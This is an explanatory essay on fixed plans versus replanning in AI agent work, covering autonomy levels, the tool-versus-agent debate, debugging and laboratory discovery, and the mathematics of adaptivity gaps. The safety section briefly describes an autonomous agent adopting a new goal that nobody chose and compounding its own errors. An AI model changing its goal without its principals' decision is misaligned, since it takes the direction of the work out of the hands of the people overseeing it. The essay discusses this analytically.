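# Fixed plans and replanning in AI work where early results change the goal

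## What is the difference between a fixed plan and replanning?

A plan is a choice of steps toward a goal. In AI work that takes many steps, a person or the AI system must choose them, either before the work starts or during it, as results arrive. For many tasks, the timing hardly matters. Someone who wants forty letters translated, for example, can list the steps at the start and find the list still right at the end. Timing matters more when debugging a program or running an experiment, because each result may change what is worth doing next, and occasionally a result shows that the goal itself was a mistake.

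These systems are built on language models, which take in text and produce text that plausibly follows it. Developers extend the models with tool calls. The model writes a request, such as a search query or a command, in a set format. Other software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. An agent is a language model that does this repeatedly. In Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents*, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang describe agents as typically just models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop".

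### From a shopping list to a change of goal

A *fixed plan* is a sequence of steps that its author chose before seeing any result and that nobody changes along the way. Suppose someone is hosting a dinner and sends a housemate to the market to buy salmon, dill, potatoes and cream. If the housemate treats the list as a fixed plan and the salmon has sold out, they still buy the dill and cream for the sauce and come home without any fish.

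A *conditional plan* contains branches for results that its author foresaw. With the plan "If there is no salmon, get trout", a cook can still make dinner when the salmon is sold out. The plan doesn't help if the fishmonger has shut for the week, unless the cook included a branch for that too.

*Replanning* means choosing the remaining steps again in light of the results so far. The housemate finds the fishmonger shut, sees good chickens at the next stall, buys two, and gets tarragon, which nobody had written down, instead of dill. This can look like following a conditional plan, since in both cases the later steps depend on earlier results, but someone who replans decides what to do after seeing the results rather than before. A cook with unlimited patience and foresight could write a branch for every possible state of the market and never need to replan, but real cooks write only two or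 three.

Buying chicken instead of fish is a *change of means*, which revises the steps but keeps the goal of dinner for six. But suppose the housemate learns from one of the guests that the whole party has a wedding to go to on Saturday. Now the dinner itself is in doubt, and the situation calls for a *change of goal*, which means revising what the work is for or what counts as finished. The housemate might well phone home about this, even if they would happily pick the tarragon without asking.

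Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, put the distinction into symbols for AI agents that answer questions by calling tools. Let q be the user's request, let a₁, a₂ and so on be the tool calls, and let o₁, o₂ and so on be the results that come back. The model acts as a policy π, a rule that turns the text in front of it into a choice of action, and the sign ~ means "drawn from". Under a fixed plan the model plans once, with nothing but the request to go on:

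(a₁, …, aₙ) ~ π(q)

Under *stepwise replanning* the model plans again after every result, with the whole history in view:

aₜ ~ π(q, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

*Triggered replanning* lies between these. The system carries out a plan until some set condition, usually a failed step, calls for a new one. If step k fails, then

new plan ~ π(q, a₁, o₁, …, aₖ, oₖ)

Otani and colleagues correctly observe that a model that replans after a trigger has the same information at that moment as a model that has been replanning all along, and that the two differ in when they use it. But replanning after a trigger depends heavily on what the trigger is. In their experiments, it is a failed tool call. The news about the wedding doesn't make any purchase fail, so a housemate who reconsidered the plan only at an empty stall could buy everything on the list for a dinner that nobody will attend.

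### Who replans, and when

The housemate could choose the tarragon alone, or phone the cook from each stall and wait for instructions. Work with AI also involves choosing who replans and when, and most familiar systems fit into a grid of those two choices. Nobody replans in the top row, so its columns show only who wrote the plan.

| | A person plans | The model plans |
|---|---|---|
| **Never replans** | A scripted pipeline | A plan that a person approves once and the software then runs unchanged |
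| **Replans at certain points** | Work that stops at checkpoints | Triggered replanning, for instance after a failed tool call |
| **Replans after every result** | A chat user who reads each answer and sets the next task | An autonomous agent |

Schluntz and Zhang call a scripted pipeline a workflow. In one of their examples, one model call outlines a document, a check tests the outline against some criteria, and another call writes the document. Workflows can also branch. A model may sort customers' messages, sending refund requests down one path and technical questions down another. This workflow is a conditional plan in code, because the model chooses only among branches that a developer wrote. Anthropic's guide recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, where they are predictable, and agents for open-ended problems, where nobody can predict how many steps the work will take.

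The chat user in the bottom row uses *human re-decomposition*, in which a person reads each result and sets the next short task for the AI. An *autonomous agent* chooses and carries out successive steps toward a goal without waiting for a person. A *checkpoint* is a point where work stops until a person reviews the results and sets or approves what comes next.

A plan that a person approves once can lead to either approach, depending on what happens after the approval. If the software runs the plan as written, it is a fixed plan made by both the model and the person. If the agent keeps revising its steps as results come in, the person has approved a goal and an outline, and the model does the replanning. People seem to take this single review seriously. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users reject 39% of the plans presented for approval but only 3% of requests to carry out a single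 action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A model's abilities do not determine which cell it belongs in. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) shows this by keeping the model, its tools and the request the same and varying only the user's role. The user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since the release of ChatGPT. An *operator* decides to read reports first and look for datasets later, while the agent suggests search terms. A *collaborator* edits the agent's draft plan and keeps some of the work, such as the data analysis. A *consultant* comments on the plan and leaves the work to the agent. In the paper's example, the consultant wants no data analysis until after seeing the research questions, and the agent removes the last step of its plan. The consultant has noticed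 that a later step depends on a result that is not yet available, and has in effect added a checkpoint to a fixed plan.

The scale, which also appears in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, has two more roles. The agent contacts an *approver* only when it meets an obstacle it cannot clear by itself, and an *observer* watches while the agent makes all the decisions. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. Even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action.

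Most actual use falls between following a fixed plan and replanning after every result. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, which cover what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. They made only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions. In effect, the person replans every ten results or so, and the model handles the steps between. In sessions where Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, each prompt led to about 16 actions. The study left out non-interactive use, which is a substantial share of the total, so it probably overstates how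 much people steer overall.

### Why the choice matters for safety

After a short AI call that a person sets and reads, nothing more happens until the person decides that it should. A wrong answer, or one that serves a purpose nobody asked for, affects later work only if the person lets it. An autonomous agent builds further steps on its own earlier ones, and Schluntz and Zhang warn that its errors can compound. The goal can also change along the way. Under human re-decomposition, a person has to consider any change of goal because that person writes the next task, whereas an agent that replans by itself can adopt a new goal that nobody chose.

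These advantages matter only if people work this way, and they will do so only if it performs nearly as well as letting an agent run on its own. If directing each step adds a day to every task, a company has a strong reason to stop.

The debate over whether person-led AI can compete with AI that acts on its own is older than today's agents. In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that even very advanced AI could remain a tool. In his account, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would score best on some measure. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool shows it to a person, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives, to use or ignore. His example was Google Maps, which suggests a route but leaves the driving to a person.

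The writer Gwern Branwen replied, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that tools of this kind will lose out to agents. Part of the argument is economic and rests on Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one part of a process helps less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If a person accounts for half the time an automated trading system takes to reach a decision, improving the software can at most double the system's speed. As the software gets faster, the person causes a larger share of the delay, so there is more to gain by removing them. The person can also come to limit accuracy. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later players mostly picked from the program's suggestions, and from around 2007 wins increasingly came from human mistakes, including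 slips of the mouse.

The rest of Branwen's case concerns intelligence. Procedures that adapt to their results can greatly outperform fixed ones. For example, a trial that tests its hypothesis as the data come in can often stop after a fraction of the sample that a fixed trial would need. An agent can also do whatever a tool does, by answering and taking no other action, so the best agent should at least equal the best tool if it has enough data to learn when acting does not help. Branwen expects people to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse". By that standard, person-led work would have to be considerably better than agents, and nearly matching them would not be enough. Branwen grants that regulation or fear of disasters might slow or stop the adoption of agents.

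The argument from intelligence is a weaker case for excluding people than it seems. The comparison with fixed trials shows that adapting works better than not adapting, but it does not show whether a person or an AI should do the adapting. A person who reads each result before choosing the next question is also adapting. Some of Branwen's other examples involve choices that no person could make in time, such as which parts of its input a neural network should concentrate on. But the network makes those choices even when it answers a single short question, so work led by a person benefits from them too. The economic argument is the real case for excluding people, and how strong it is depends on how long people take and how much their choices add.

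Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took the opposite view of the incentives. He argued that people want AI for particular services, such as translation or engineering design, and that a good service delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". A large enough collection of services, including the service of developing new ones, could do anything useful that a general, self-improving agent could do, so Drexler saw no compelling reason to build the agent. Such a service can replan freely within its bounds, while people decide what to ask for and what to do with the answer.

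Drexler accepted Branwen's point about speed for tactical decisions, such as those in missile defence or high-frequency trading, and expected competition to lead people to hand these to machines. He thought people could still make strategic decisions, where quality matters more than speed, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer a person excellent options. Where a strategy needs an instant response, people can authorise it beforehand, as US nuclear planners have done with counterstrikes. That is a conditional plan, with the same weakness as "if there is no salmon, get trout". Drexler judged that surprises demanding a superhumanly fast change of strategy would be rare, but he was thinking of crises, in which a slow answer could be fatal. In exploratory work a slow answer only causes delay, but surprises are routine, and each one brings another delay. He also conceded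 that there is no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents, and thought that someone would probably build general agents unless others actively prevented it.

Since then the commercial pressure has run largely as Branwen expected. AI companies make their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code was working for longer stretches without a person. In August 2026 Anthropic also made an automated check, rather than a person's approval of each action, the default on several of its Claude Code plans. That changed who can veto a single action but did not settle who chooses the direction of the work. In the sessions from the months before,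 people made most of the planning decisions and few of the execution decisions, which looks much like Drexler's division between strategy and tactics.

Whether that division can last depends on two quantities that neither Branwen nor Drexler measured for this kind of work. The first is what theorists call the adaptivity gap, the ratio of the value of replanning as results come in to the value of the best plan fixed in advance. The second, which matters where replanning is worth a great deal, is how much of the gain is lost to delays and mistakes when a person does the replanning.

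## In which tasks does an early result change what should be done next?

Replanning is useful only when a result gives a reason to change the remaining steps. A result can determine which of the options the planner foresaw to take, reveal an option nobody had listed, or show that the goal should change, and a single software bug can do all three.

Suppose a company bills its customers using a program that adds up each customer's purchases every night. One morning some totals are too high. A programmer first suspects the code that applies discounts, because a colleague changed it last week, and then the code that converts currencies. The programmer runs the discount code on a purchase whose correct price they know, and it gives the right answer. This result *selects* the next step, testing the currency code. The programmer could have written that step down before starting, as a branch in a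 conditional plan.

The currency code, the last item on the list, passes too. The programmer then reads the night's logs to see what data went in, and finds that one shop's file arrived twice and the program loaded both copies. The arithmetic was correct. Reading the logs *revealed* a cause that was not on the list, and the new steps, such as making the program reject a second copy, were not in any branch of the plan. This is a change of means, since the aim is still to get the totals right.

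Then the programmer finds that the duplicates began in March and that the company has sent three rounds of invoices since. Repairing the program would finish the assigned job, but some customers would still have paid too much. The result has led to a *change of goal*, because what matters now is whether to correct the invoices already sent. No test of the code can answer that, and the decision may not be the programmer's.

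### Debugging as hypothesis testing

Software engineers have long described debugging as a small-scale version of the scientific method. Zeller's textbook chapter *Scientific Debugging* sets out the steps. The programmer observes a failure, invents a hypothesis about its cause, predicts what they would see if it were true, and runs an experiment to check. They refine the hypothesis if the prediction holds and invent another if it fails. They stop when there is nothing left to refine and they have a diagnosis that explains the failure and predicts that it will disappear after the fix.

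In Zeller's worked example, as in the invoice case, an early result changes what to do next. A small program should sort the numbers 11 and 14, but it prints 0 and 11. Zeller suspects the sorting function. If that function causes the error, it should be receiving the correct input, 11 and 14. A debugger shows that it receives 11, 14 and 0, so the error starts earlier in the program. When Zeller manually changes the count of numbers to two, the output is correct. The cause is a line that passes on a count one too large.

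Developers seem to work roughly this way. *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (2023) cites a survey in which every developer formed hypotheses and then checked them, whether or not they had formal training.

Zeller compares debugging to Mastermind, a game in which one player guesses a hidden row of coloured pegs and the other replies with how many are right. The comparison is meant to show that players should keep a record of their guesses, and it does that well. But the standard game has 1,296 possible codes, and both players know all of them before the first guess, so each reply can only narrow down a known list. Searching a program's history for the change that introduced a fault works the same way, as long as one of the recorded changes is to blame. In most debugging, the programmer has to come up with the list of possible causes, and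 the real one may not be on it.

In *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid*, Alaboudi and LaToza (2020) measured how often developers' hypotheses about a bug are correct. They asked 20 developers to debug three web programs of 36 to 45 lines and to write down their hypotheses after watching the program go wrong, after reading the code, and once they could run and edit it. In the sessions without help, only 3 of the 27 initial hypotheses were correct. By the end, 15 of the developers' 38 hypotheses were correct.

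In other sessions the researchers gave the developers a hint. Pointing to two places in the code, one of which contained the defect, made no significant difference. Offering two possible explanations, one right and one wrong, did help. Developers given the explanations fixed the defect in 16 of 20 sessions, compared with 11 of 20 for those with no hint. The paper says this hint made developers six times more likely to succeed, but that figure is an odds ratio adjusted for experience and task, and the raw difference is much smaller. With so few sessions, the size of the effect is uncertain. It makes sense that the explanations helped more than the locations, because developers only had to choose between two answers instead of finding one themselves.

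The researchers had seen something similar in recordings of programmers at work. One developer spent about 20 minutes testing causes suggested on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Then two viewers of the live stream suggested a problem with how the program linked to a library, and a three-word search led to the fix.

A system can find the right explanation but fail to choose it. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) proposes an AI system that diagnoses problems through dialogue, so it measures separately whether the system ever came up with a suitable explanation and whether it settled on one.

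### Experiments in science

The psychologists David Klahr and Kevin Dunbar built a theory of discovery around a similar idea. They describe a scientist as searching two spaces at once, one of hypotheses and one of experiments. The current hypothesis guides the choice of experiment, and the result either tests that hypothesis or suggests a new one. They studied this in *Developmental Differences in Scientific Discovery Processes* (Dunbar and Klahr, 1988) using BigTrak, a programmable toy tank. Twenty students learned to use every key except "repeat", which took a number, and then had to find out what the number did.

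"Repeat 2" makes the tank carry out the last two instructions once more. None of the twenty students started with a rule of that kind. Seventeen assumed that the number was how many times to repeat something, as it was for the keys they already knew. Nineteen worked out the rule, after about 20 minutes on average. Thirteen students got the right kind of rule from the result of an experiment, and the other seven reached it by thinking about what they had already seen.

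How much the students could learn depended heavily on which experiment they ran. "Forward 1, repeat 1" moves the tank in the same way under nearly every rule they considered, so they could not use the result to tell those rules apart. When a program has three different instructions followed by "repeat 2", the tank's movement fits only the correct rule, and a student who ran it without any hypothesis could work out the rule by watching the tank.

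Dunbar and Klahr then asked ten more students to list all the ways the key might work before running any experiments. Five listed the correct rule, and the other five discovered it only from an experiment. The same movement of the tank could therefore point one student to a rule already on their list and another to a rule they hadn't thought of, so whether a task holds surprises depends partly on who is planning it. *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery* (Schunn and Klahr, 1995) later added two more spaces, for ways of representing data and for types of experiment, so a surprising result may change those as well.

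The toy tank does not show how often working scientists meet such surprises. *How scientists think* describes Dunbar's year in four leading molecular biology laboratories at a US university. Dunbar recorded their weekly meetings and interviewed the presenting scientist before and after, because scientists often could not remember later how an idea had developed. In four meetings of one laboratory, coders classed 22 results as expected and 18 as unexpected. Another 30 came from exploratory experiments, for which the scientists had made no prediction.

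*Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues, 2004), which Dunbar co-wrote, reports a larger count. At 12 meetings in three molecular biology laboratories, scientists presented 417 results from 165 experiments, and 223 of those results (53%) went against their predictions. An expected result usually led to the next experiment in the planned sequence, but after an unexpected one the scientists looked for an explanation.

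The scientists at first blamed the method, for instance a wrong incubation temperature, for 196 of the 223 surprises, and offered a theoretical explanation for only 27. They followed up 154 of the surprises, and 84 of these appeared again. For those 84, they gave 51 theoretical explanations and 33 methodological ones, so new theory came mostly from surprises that had appeared again. More than half of the results interrupted the plan, but the usual next step was a check that an experienced biologist could have written into the plan as a branch.

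The share of surprises is probably lower in ordinary laboratory work. Dunbar chose these laboratories for their innovative work, and scientists may be keener to discuss a puzzling result at a meeting than a routine one.

At one of the meetings Dunbar recorded, an unexpected result changed the research question. A researcher was studying two types of immune cell, one that causes a disease in the heart and one that causes a disease in the joints. (Dunbar disguised the details to protect the laboratory.) Each type should have appeared only in its own organ, but both appeared in both. Everyone had assumed that a single mechanism let the cells enter an organ and start a disease there, but the group concluded that there were two separate mechanisms. They still wanted to explain the disease, but asking what draws each type of cell to its organ was no longer enough. Research goals often have a theory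 built into them in this way, so it is hard to draw a sharp line between a change of means and a change of goal.

Some people keep their original goal even when an early result gives them reason to change it. In a simulated genetics experiment by Dunbar, summarised on the website Global Cognition, some students responded to puzzling results by looking for more support for their original hypothesis, and none of them found the real mechanism. Others made explaining the puzzling results their new goal, and they tended to find the mechanism. The students chose their own approach, though, so those who changed goals may simply have been better reasoners.

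### Tasks with a stable structure

A step can need an earlier result without the result changing what the step is. To answer "When did the university attended by the author of this novel open?", someone with a suitable database looks up the author, then the author's university, then its founding date. They cannot do the second search until they have the author's name, but they can write down all three searches before starting and leave blanks for the names. Usually the results only fill in the blanks, but the planned searches may have to change, for example if the author went to two universities. Experiments on planning in AI agents often use questions like this.

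A task's length is a poor guide to whether its structure is stable. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) left an AI agent to improve the design of an image-recognition network for about ten weeks. The longest training run took about six days, and the agent had nothing to decide until the run ended. In each of the roughly 100 experiments, the agent followed the same procedure of proposing one change, training the network, and keeping the change if the score improved.

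The proposals were much less predictable. In older automated searches, people specify the possible designs beforehand, so results can only select among them. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent came up with its own hypotheses, and one early idea produced about 80% of the total gain on the small set of images used at first. The project therefore combined a fixed procedure with replanning inside it. People made some of the larger changes of direction, occasionally stepping in to change the brief, the tools or the scale of the problem. By contrast, half of the developers who worked without hints on a 37-line program in Alaboudi and LaToza's study failed to fix it.

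A task's difficulty is also separate from whether its early results change what should be done next. Forty letters in an obscure dialect may be very hard to translate, but the next step after each letter is still to translate another. The invoice bug was easy to understand once someone read the logs, yet the work ended with a question that nobody had planned for.

### Signs to look for before starting

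Writing out the plan with a blank for each result can help show whether an early result will change the next step. If the blanks will hold only names and numbers, a fixed plan will probably do. If a blank has to hold an instruction, as in "then fix whatever is wrong", somebody will have to choose that step later.

The exercise can mislead when the problem description points to the wrong place, because the plan then looks complete. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on bugs in software that runs across several machines, including one in a program called ZooKeeper. The bug report emphasised the part that handles voting among servers, and agents often narrowed their search to that part's folder, but the cause was in a file outside it.

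What an early result can change also depends on where the list of possible answers comes from. Results can only select from a closed list, like the codes in Mastermind, but a list the planner had to think up is probably missing something. In Dunbar and Klahr's study, ten people listed about four hypotheses each, and half of them still left out the right one. Feeling sure isn't much of a guide either. When 22 children tried to work out the repeat key, 14 said they were certain they had the rule, but only two had found it.

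Past experience with similar work is better evidence. A payroll that has run the same way for fifty months will probably do so again, while a laboratory where half the predictions fail should expect to replan. But a long record of success can make a real discovery look like a mistake. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 saw a pattern in a crystal that was impossible under the accepted rules of crystallography. Other scientists were hostile to the finding for years, but the pattern came from a new kind of crystal, and Shechtman later won a Nobel Prize for the discovery.

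These checks are not much use for spotting a change of goal, because the reasons for one often lie outside the task. It is more useful to ask who has already used the output. If wrong totals have gone into invoices, finding the cause will almost certainly raise the question of what to do about them. A clear test for when the work is finished does not remove the problem, because "tonight's totals are correct" would have passed as soon as the programmer blocked the duplicate file. Sometimes, though, nobody knows who uses the output, as can easily happen with old software.

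Zeller accepts that programmers cannot always tell beforehand whether a problem is simple, and suggests a time limit. If ten minutes of informal debugging have not found the defect, the programmer should write the problem down and start testing hypotheses systematically. The limit prompts replanning even when no step has failed, so it would have been useful in the invoice case, where every test of the code passed.

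## How much is it worth to see each result before choosing the next step?

Waiting for a result before choosing the next step takes time, and often it only confirms what the planner would have done anyway. *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem* (Dean, Goemans and Vondrák, 2008) proposed a ratio, the adaptivity gap, to measure how much the waiting can gain. In the paper, a planner packs a knapsack with items of uncertain size and learns each item's size only by putting it in.

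The same problem applies to scheduling jobs before a deadline. In one of their examples, with sizes changed to hours, a researcher has a computer for ten hours and wants to finish as many of three jobs as possible. Job A takes either two hours or six, with equal probability. Job B always takes eight hours. Job C takes either four hours or nine, also with equal probability. A job still running when the time is up does not count.

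No fixed order finishes more than 1.5 jobs on average. For example, in the order A, B, C, B just fits after a short A but not after a long one. A researcher who waits to see how long A takes can run B after a short A and C after a long one. C then finishes half the time, and the average rises to 1.75 jobs.

Seeing the first result therefore improves the outcome by a factor of 1.75/1.5, or about 1.17. The adaptivity gap of a whole class of problems is the largest such factor that any case in the class can produce:

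adaptivity gap = sup over I of ADAPT(I) / NONADAPT(I)

Here, I is one case, such as the three jobs above. ADAPT(I) is the average value of the best policy that can use earlier results, and NONADAPT(I) is the average value of the best fixed plan. "Sup" means the largest value of the ratio, or the limit the ratios approach if there is no largest value. The gap is never below 1, because a planner who sees results can always ignore them.

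Dean and colleagues proved that the gap for their knapsack problem is at most 4. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Stochastic Knapsack*, found cases where seeing results improves the outcome by a factor of about 1.37. The exact gap is unknown, but it lies between these two figures.

The gap describes the worst case for the fixed plan, and most cases are milder. It also compares the best possible fixed plan with the best possible replanning policy, however hard they are to find. The gap is therefore only an upper limit on what replanning can gain, since a real person or agent may replan badly and do worse than a good fixed plan.

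### When a fixed plan keeps most of the value

For one broad class of problems, Asadpour and Nazerzadeh (2009), in *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions*, found that the best fixed plan always achieves at least 63% of what the best adaptive policy achieves. The worst-case ratio of the adaptive result to the fixed one is exactly e/(e−1), or about 1.58.

Their theorem has several conditions. The planner picks from a known list of options, and knows the odds of each option's possible outcomes. The outcomes are independent, so one result reveals nothing about the options not yet tried. Picking another option never lowers the total value, but it adds less the more the planner already has. Finally, there is a limit on what the planner may pick, such as "no more than twenty options" or "no more than one from each group". (The general name for limits of this kind is a matroid.)

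A telephone survey meets these conditions. A company might want to reach 100 people, each of whom answers only one call in a hundred, and have 10,000 calls to do it with. The best fixed plan is to call everyone 100 times, which reaches about 63 people. Calling each person until they answer, then moving on to the next, reaches about 96. This is a small version of the case that Asadpour and Nazerzadeh used to show that the gap can't be lower than 1.58. The ratio approaches 1.58 as the number of people grows, each person answers more rarely, and the number of calls increases to match.

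The proof that the gap can't be higher turns the best adaptive policy into a fixed plan. Let A be the adaptive policy's average value, and let yⱼ be the probability that it ends up picking option j. Now imagine a planner who ignores all results and adds options at random over one unit of time, with option j arriving at rate yⱼ. Call this planner's average value at time t V(t). Adding everything that the adaptive policy picks would, on average, bring the total up to at least A. Because of diminishing returns, the gains from adding those options separately sum to at least the gain from adding them all together. The random planner's value must therefore grow at least as fast as its remaining shortfall:

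dV/dt ≥ A − V, and so V(1) ≥ (1 − 1/e) A

The last step replaces the random plan with a definite one that stays within the limit and is worth at least as much. The argument requires independent outcomes, because option j must have the same odds of success whether the planner picks it blindly or in response to earlier results. When outcomes are independent, the planner can learn from earlier results what they still lack, but not which untried option will supply it.

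A simple way to replan is to pick the option with the highest expected gain at each step. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh proved that when the only limit is on the number of picks, this achieves at least 63% of the best adaptive value, the same guarantee as for the best fixed plan. Either could do much better in a typical case.

### When a fixed plan falls far behind

The comparison changes greatly if the company has to reach everyone. A fixed plan then needs about 754 calls to each person, or 75,400 in all, for a 95% chance of success, while the caller who crosses off names needs about 10,000 on average. The people and the odds are the same, but the company can no longer settle for most of the value. Debugging is usually like this second survey, because ruling out most of the possible causes doesn't fix the bug.

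Asadpour and Nazerzadeh also showed what happens when results aren't independent. Suppose that one of 100 boxes holds a prize, a note names the box, and a player may open two things, which can include the note. A player who must choose both in advance does best to open two boxes and wins 2% of the time. A player who can read the note first always wins, so the gap is a factor of 50, and it grows in proportion to the number of boxes. Reading the night's logs in the invoice case was much like reading the note, because it showed where to look but didn't fix anything by itself.

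The gap is not always large, even when results depend on each other. In *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity*, Fujii and Sakaue (2019) studied a planner choosing advertisements, including a case where no customer can respond to more than one of them. If one advertisement wins a customer over, the planner learns that the others would not have. Fujii and Sakaue proved that a fixed choice of advertisements still achieves more than half the value of an adaptive one. The planner gains most from adapting when an easily obtained result points to a valuable option, as the note does.

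Costs can also widen the gap. Suppose a task needs one success, worth 1, and each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding and costs just under 0.095. A planner who must buy all the attempts in advance does best to buy only one, for an expected profit of about 0.005. A planner who can stop after the first success has an expected profit of about 0.052, ten times as much.

Barak, Berlin and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Knapsack with Costs*, found the same effect in scheduling. When jobs cost money to run, the gap grows in proportion to the ratio of cost to profit in the least profitable job. If a job costs 99 and pays 100 when it finishes on time, one missed deadline cancels the profit from 99 successes. Letting the planner stop early does not fully solve the problem, because a job worth skipping may come before one worth running. However, a simple conditional plan, with a fixed order and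 a rule for each job such as "skip this one unless three hours remain", stays within a constant factor of the best adaptive policy.

### The first faulty version among 1,000

In one common debugging task, the test results depend on one another and the programmer has to finish the search. The programmer has 1,000 saved versions of a program, knows that the last one is faulty, and must find the first version with the fault. Once the fault appeared, it stayed in every later version, and testing a version reliably shows whether it has the fault.

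If the programmer must choose all the tests before seeing any results, they need 999. If they skipped even one version, such as version 400, they couldn't tell whether the fault first appeared in 400 or 401. Brânzei, Paparas and Recker (2020), in *Searching, Sorting, and Cake Cutting in Rounds*, explain that someone with a single round of questions "must be prepared in advance for every possible configuration of answers".

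With two rounds, the programmer can first test 31 versions spaced evenly through the history. The results show which of 32 stretches contains the first faulty version. Each stretch has at most 32 candidates, so 31 more tests in the second round will find it, for a total of 62.

In general, m tests in one round divide the remaining candidates into m + 1 groups, and the results show which group to keep. After k rounds the programmer can tell apart (m + 1)ᵏ candidates, so the search works if (m + 1)ᵏ is at least 1,000.

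| Rounds (k) | Tests per round (m) | Candidates covered, (m + 1)ᵏ | Total tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 1,000 | 999 |
| 2 | 31 | 1,024 | 62 |
| 3 | 9 | 1,000 | 27 |
| 5 | 3 | 1,024 | 15 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,024 | 10 |

Going from one round to ten saves 989 tests. Pausing once to look at the results saves 937 of those, and a second pause saves another 35. More generally, Brânzei and colleagues proved that searching n ordered items in k rounds takes a number of tests proportional to k·n^(1/k), which falls steeply at first and then levels off as k grows.

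The best number of rounds depends on which resource is scarce. If each test takes a day and the programmer has enough computers to run all the tests in a round at once, two rounds take two days and ten rounds take ten. A team in a hurry might choose two rounds, even though that means running 62 tests instead of 10. If a person has to read the results and set up the next round, each round also takes some of that person's time, though in this search a short script could do the job.

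*Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) used the same kind of search to prove that some gaps grow almost in proportion to the size of the problem. Its fixed planner tests versions one at a time in a set order and may stop once the answer is clear, which is a small advantage over the programmer with one round of tests. With n versions to test, any set order still takes at least n/8 tests on average, while a planner who halves the candidates each time needs only about log₂ n. The gap, measured here as the ratio of the two test counts, therefore grows at least as fast as n/log n.

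Their proof assumes the fault is equally likely to have started at any point, every test gives the right answer, and the search continues until the answer is certain. The n/8 bound is cautious. For 1,000 versions, even the best fixed order averages about 500 tests, because t tests chosen in advance can identify at most t of the possible answers. This search also has diminishing returns in the sense Golovin and Krause defined for adaptive choices, so diminishing returns alone don't keep the gap small when results depend on each other and the search has to finish.

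### How many looks are enough?

The pattern in the table also appears in more complicated problems. In *Adaptivity Complexity for Causal Graph Discovery*, Choo and Shiragur (2023) studied how to work out which of n variables cause which others, using experiments that set a variable to a chosen value. They were motivated by the example of an institute where scientists propose a batch of experiments, technicians run them, and the two groups meet to decide what to do next, so each additional batch requires another meeting. If the variables form a simple chain, a single batch may need a number of experiments proportional to n, while choosing each experiment after seeing the last result takes only about log n. With r batches, the worst-case number is proportional to r·n^(1/r), the same expression as for the faulty version.

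In practice, replanning only a few times can be nearly as good as replanning after every result. *The Power of Adaptivity for Stochastic Submodular Cover* (Ghuge, Gupta and Nagarajan, 2021) tested this on problems where a planner must reach a target at the lowest cost, for example by choosing medical tests until only one diagnosis fits. On real data sets with about 1,200 items, planning in six or seven rounds cost almost as little as choosing each item after seeing the previous result. About six rounds were also enough for diagnosis problems, both with roughly 400 possible scenarios from real data and with 10,000 artificial ones.

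However, stopping one round too soon can be very inefficient. For the same kind of problem, *Stochastic Submodular Cover with Limited Adaptivity* (2018) proves that, for any number of rounds r, there is a case where r rounds are far less efficient than full adaptivity but r + 1 rounds are enough. A team that plans three checkpoints for a task that needs four may lose most of the benefit of adapting.

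Barak and Talgam-Cohen asked how much a planner gains from a single look. They mostly studied a harsher version of the knapsack problem, in which overfilling the knapsack loses everything in it. For example, a drone collects samples on a limited battery and loses them all if the battery runs out. The planner may check the battery a set number of times, and between checks it must choose without knowing how much charge is left.

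One check can multiply the average value by at most 1 + ln 2, or about 1.69, and some cases come arbitrarily close to this limit. Unlimited checks at least double the value in some cases, and never multiply it by more than 8.47. Where they double it, one check can account for a factor of at most 1.69, so the remaining checks must contribute a further factor of at least 2/1.69, or about 1.18.

They also proved that a constant number of checks, however many items there are, brings the planner within a factor of about 6.44 of the best adaptive policy. A factor of six is a large loss, so this guarantee is little help in judging whether five checks are nearly as good as fifty. The size of the factor may reflect the difficulty of the proof more than the value of the checks.

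Barak and Talgam-Cohen also apply the idea to AI, writing that follow-up questions and repeated checking can quickly make work with an AI agent expensive while often adding little benefit. They offer this as a reason to study limited adaptivity but do not measure it. The knapsack results cannot establish it either, because a follow-up question to an agent may reveal much more than how much room is left in the knapsack.

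### What the ratio leaves out

The gap is not a useful measure for some of the tasks where replanning matters most. Dean and colleagues point out that it applies only where a fixed plan makes sense. A programmer can set the order of 999 tests in advance, but a plan with a step like "then fix whatever is wrong" is not fixed, so there is no fixed plan to compare replanning with.

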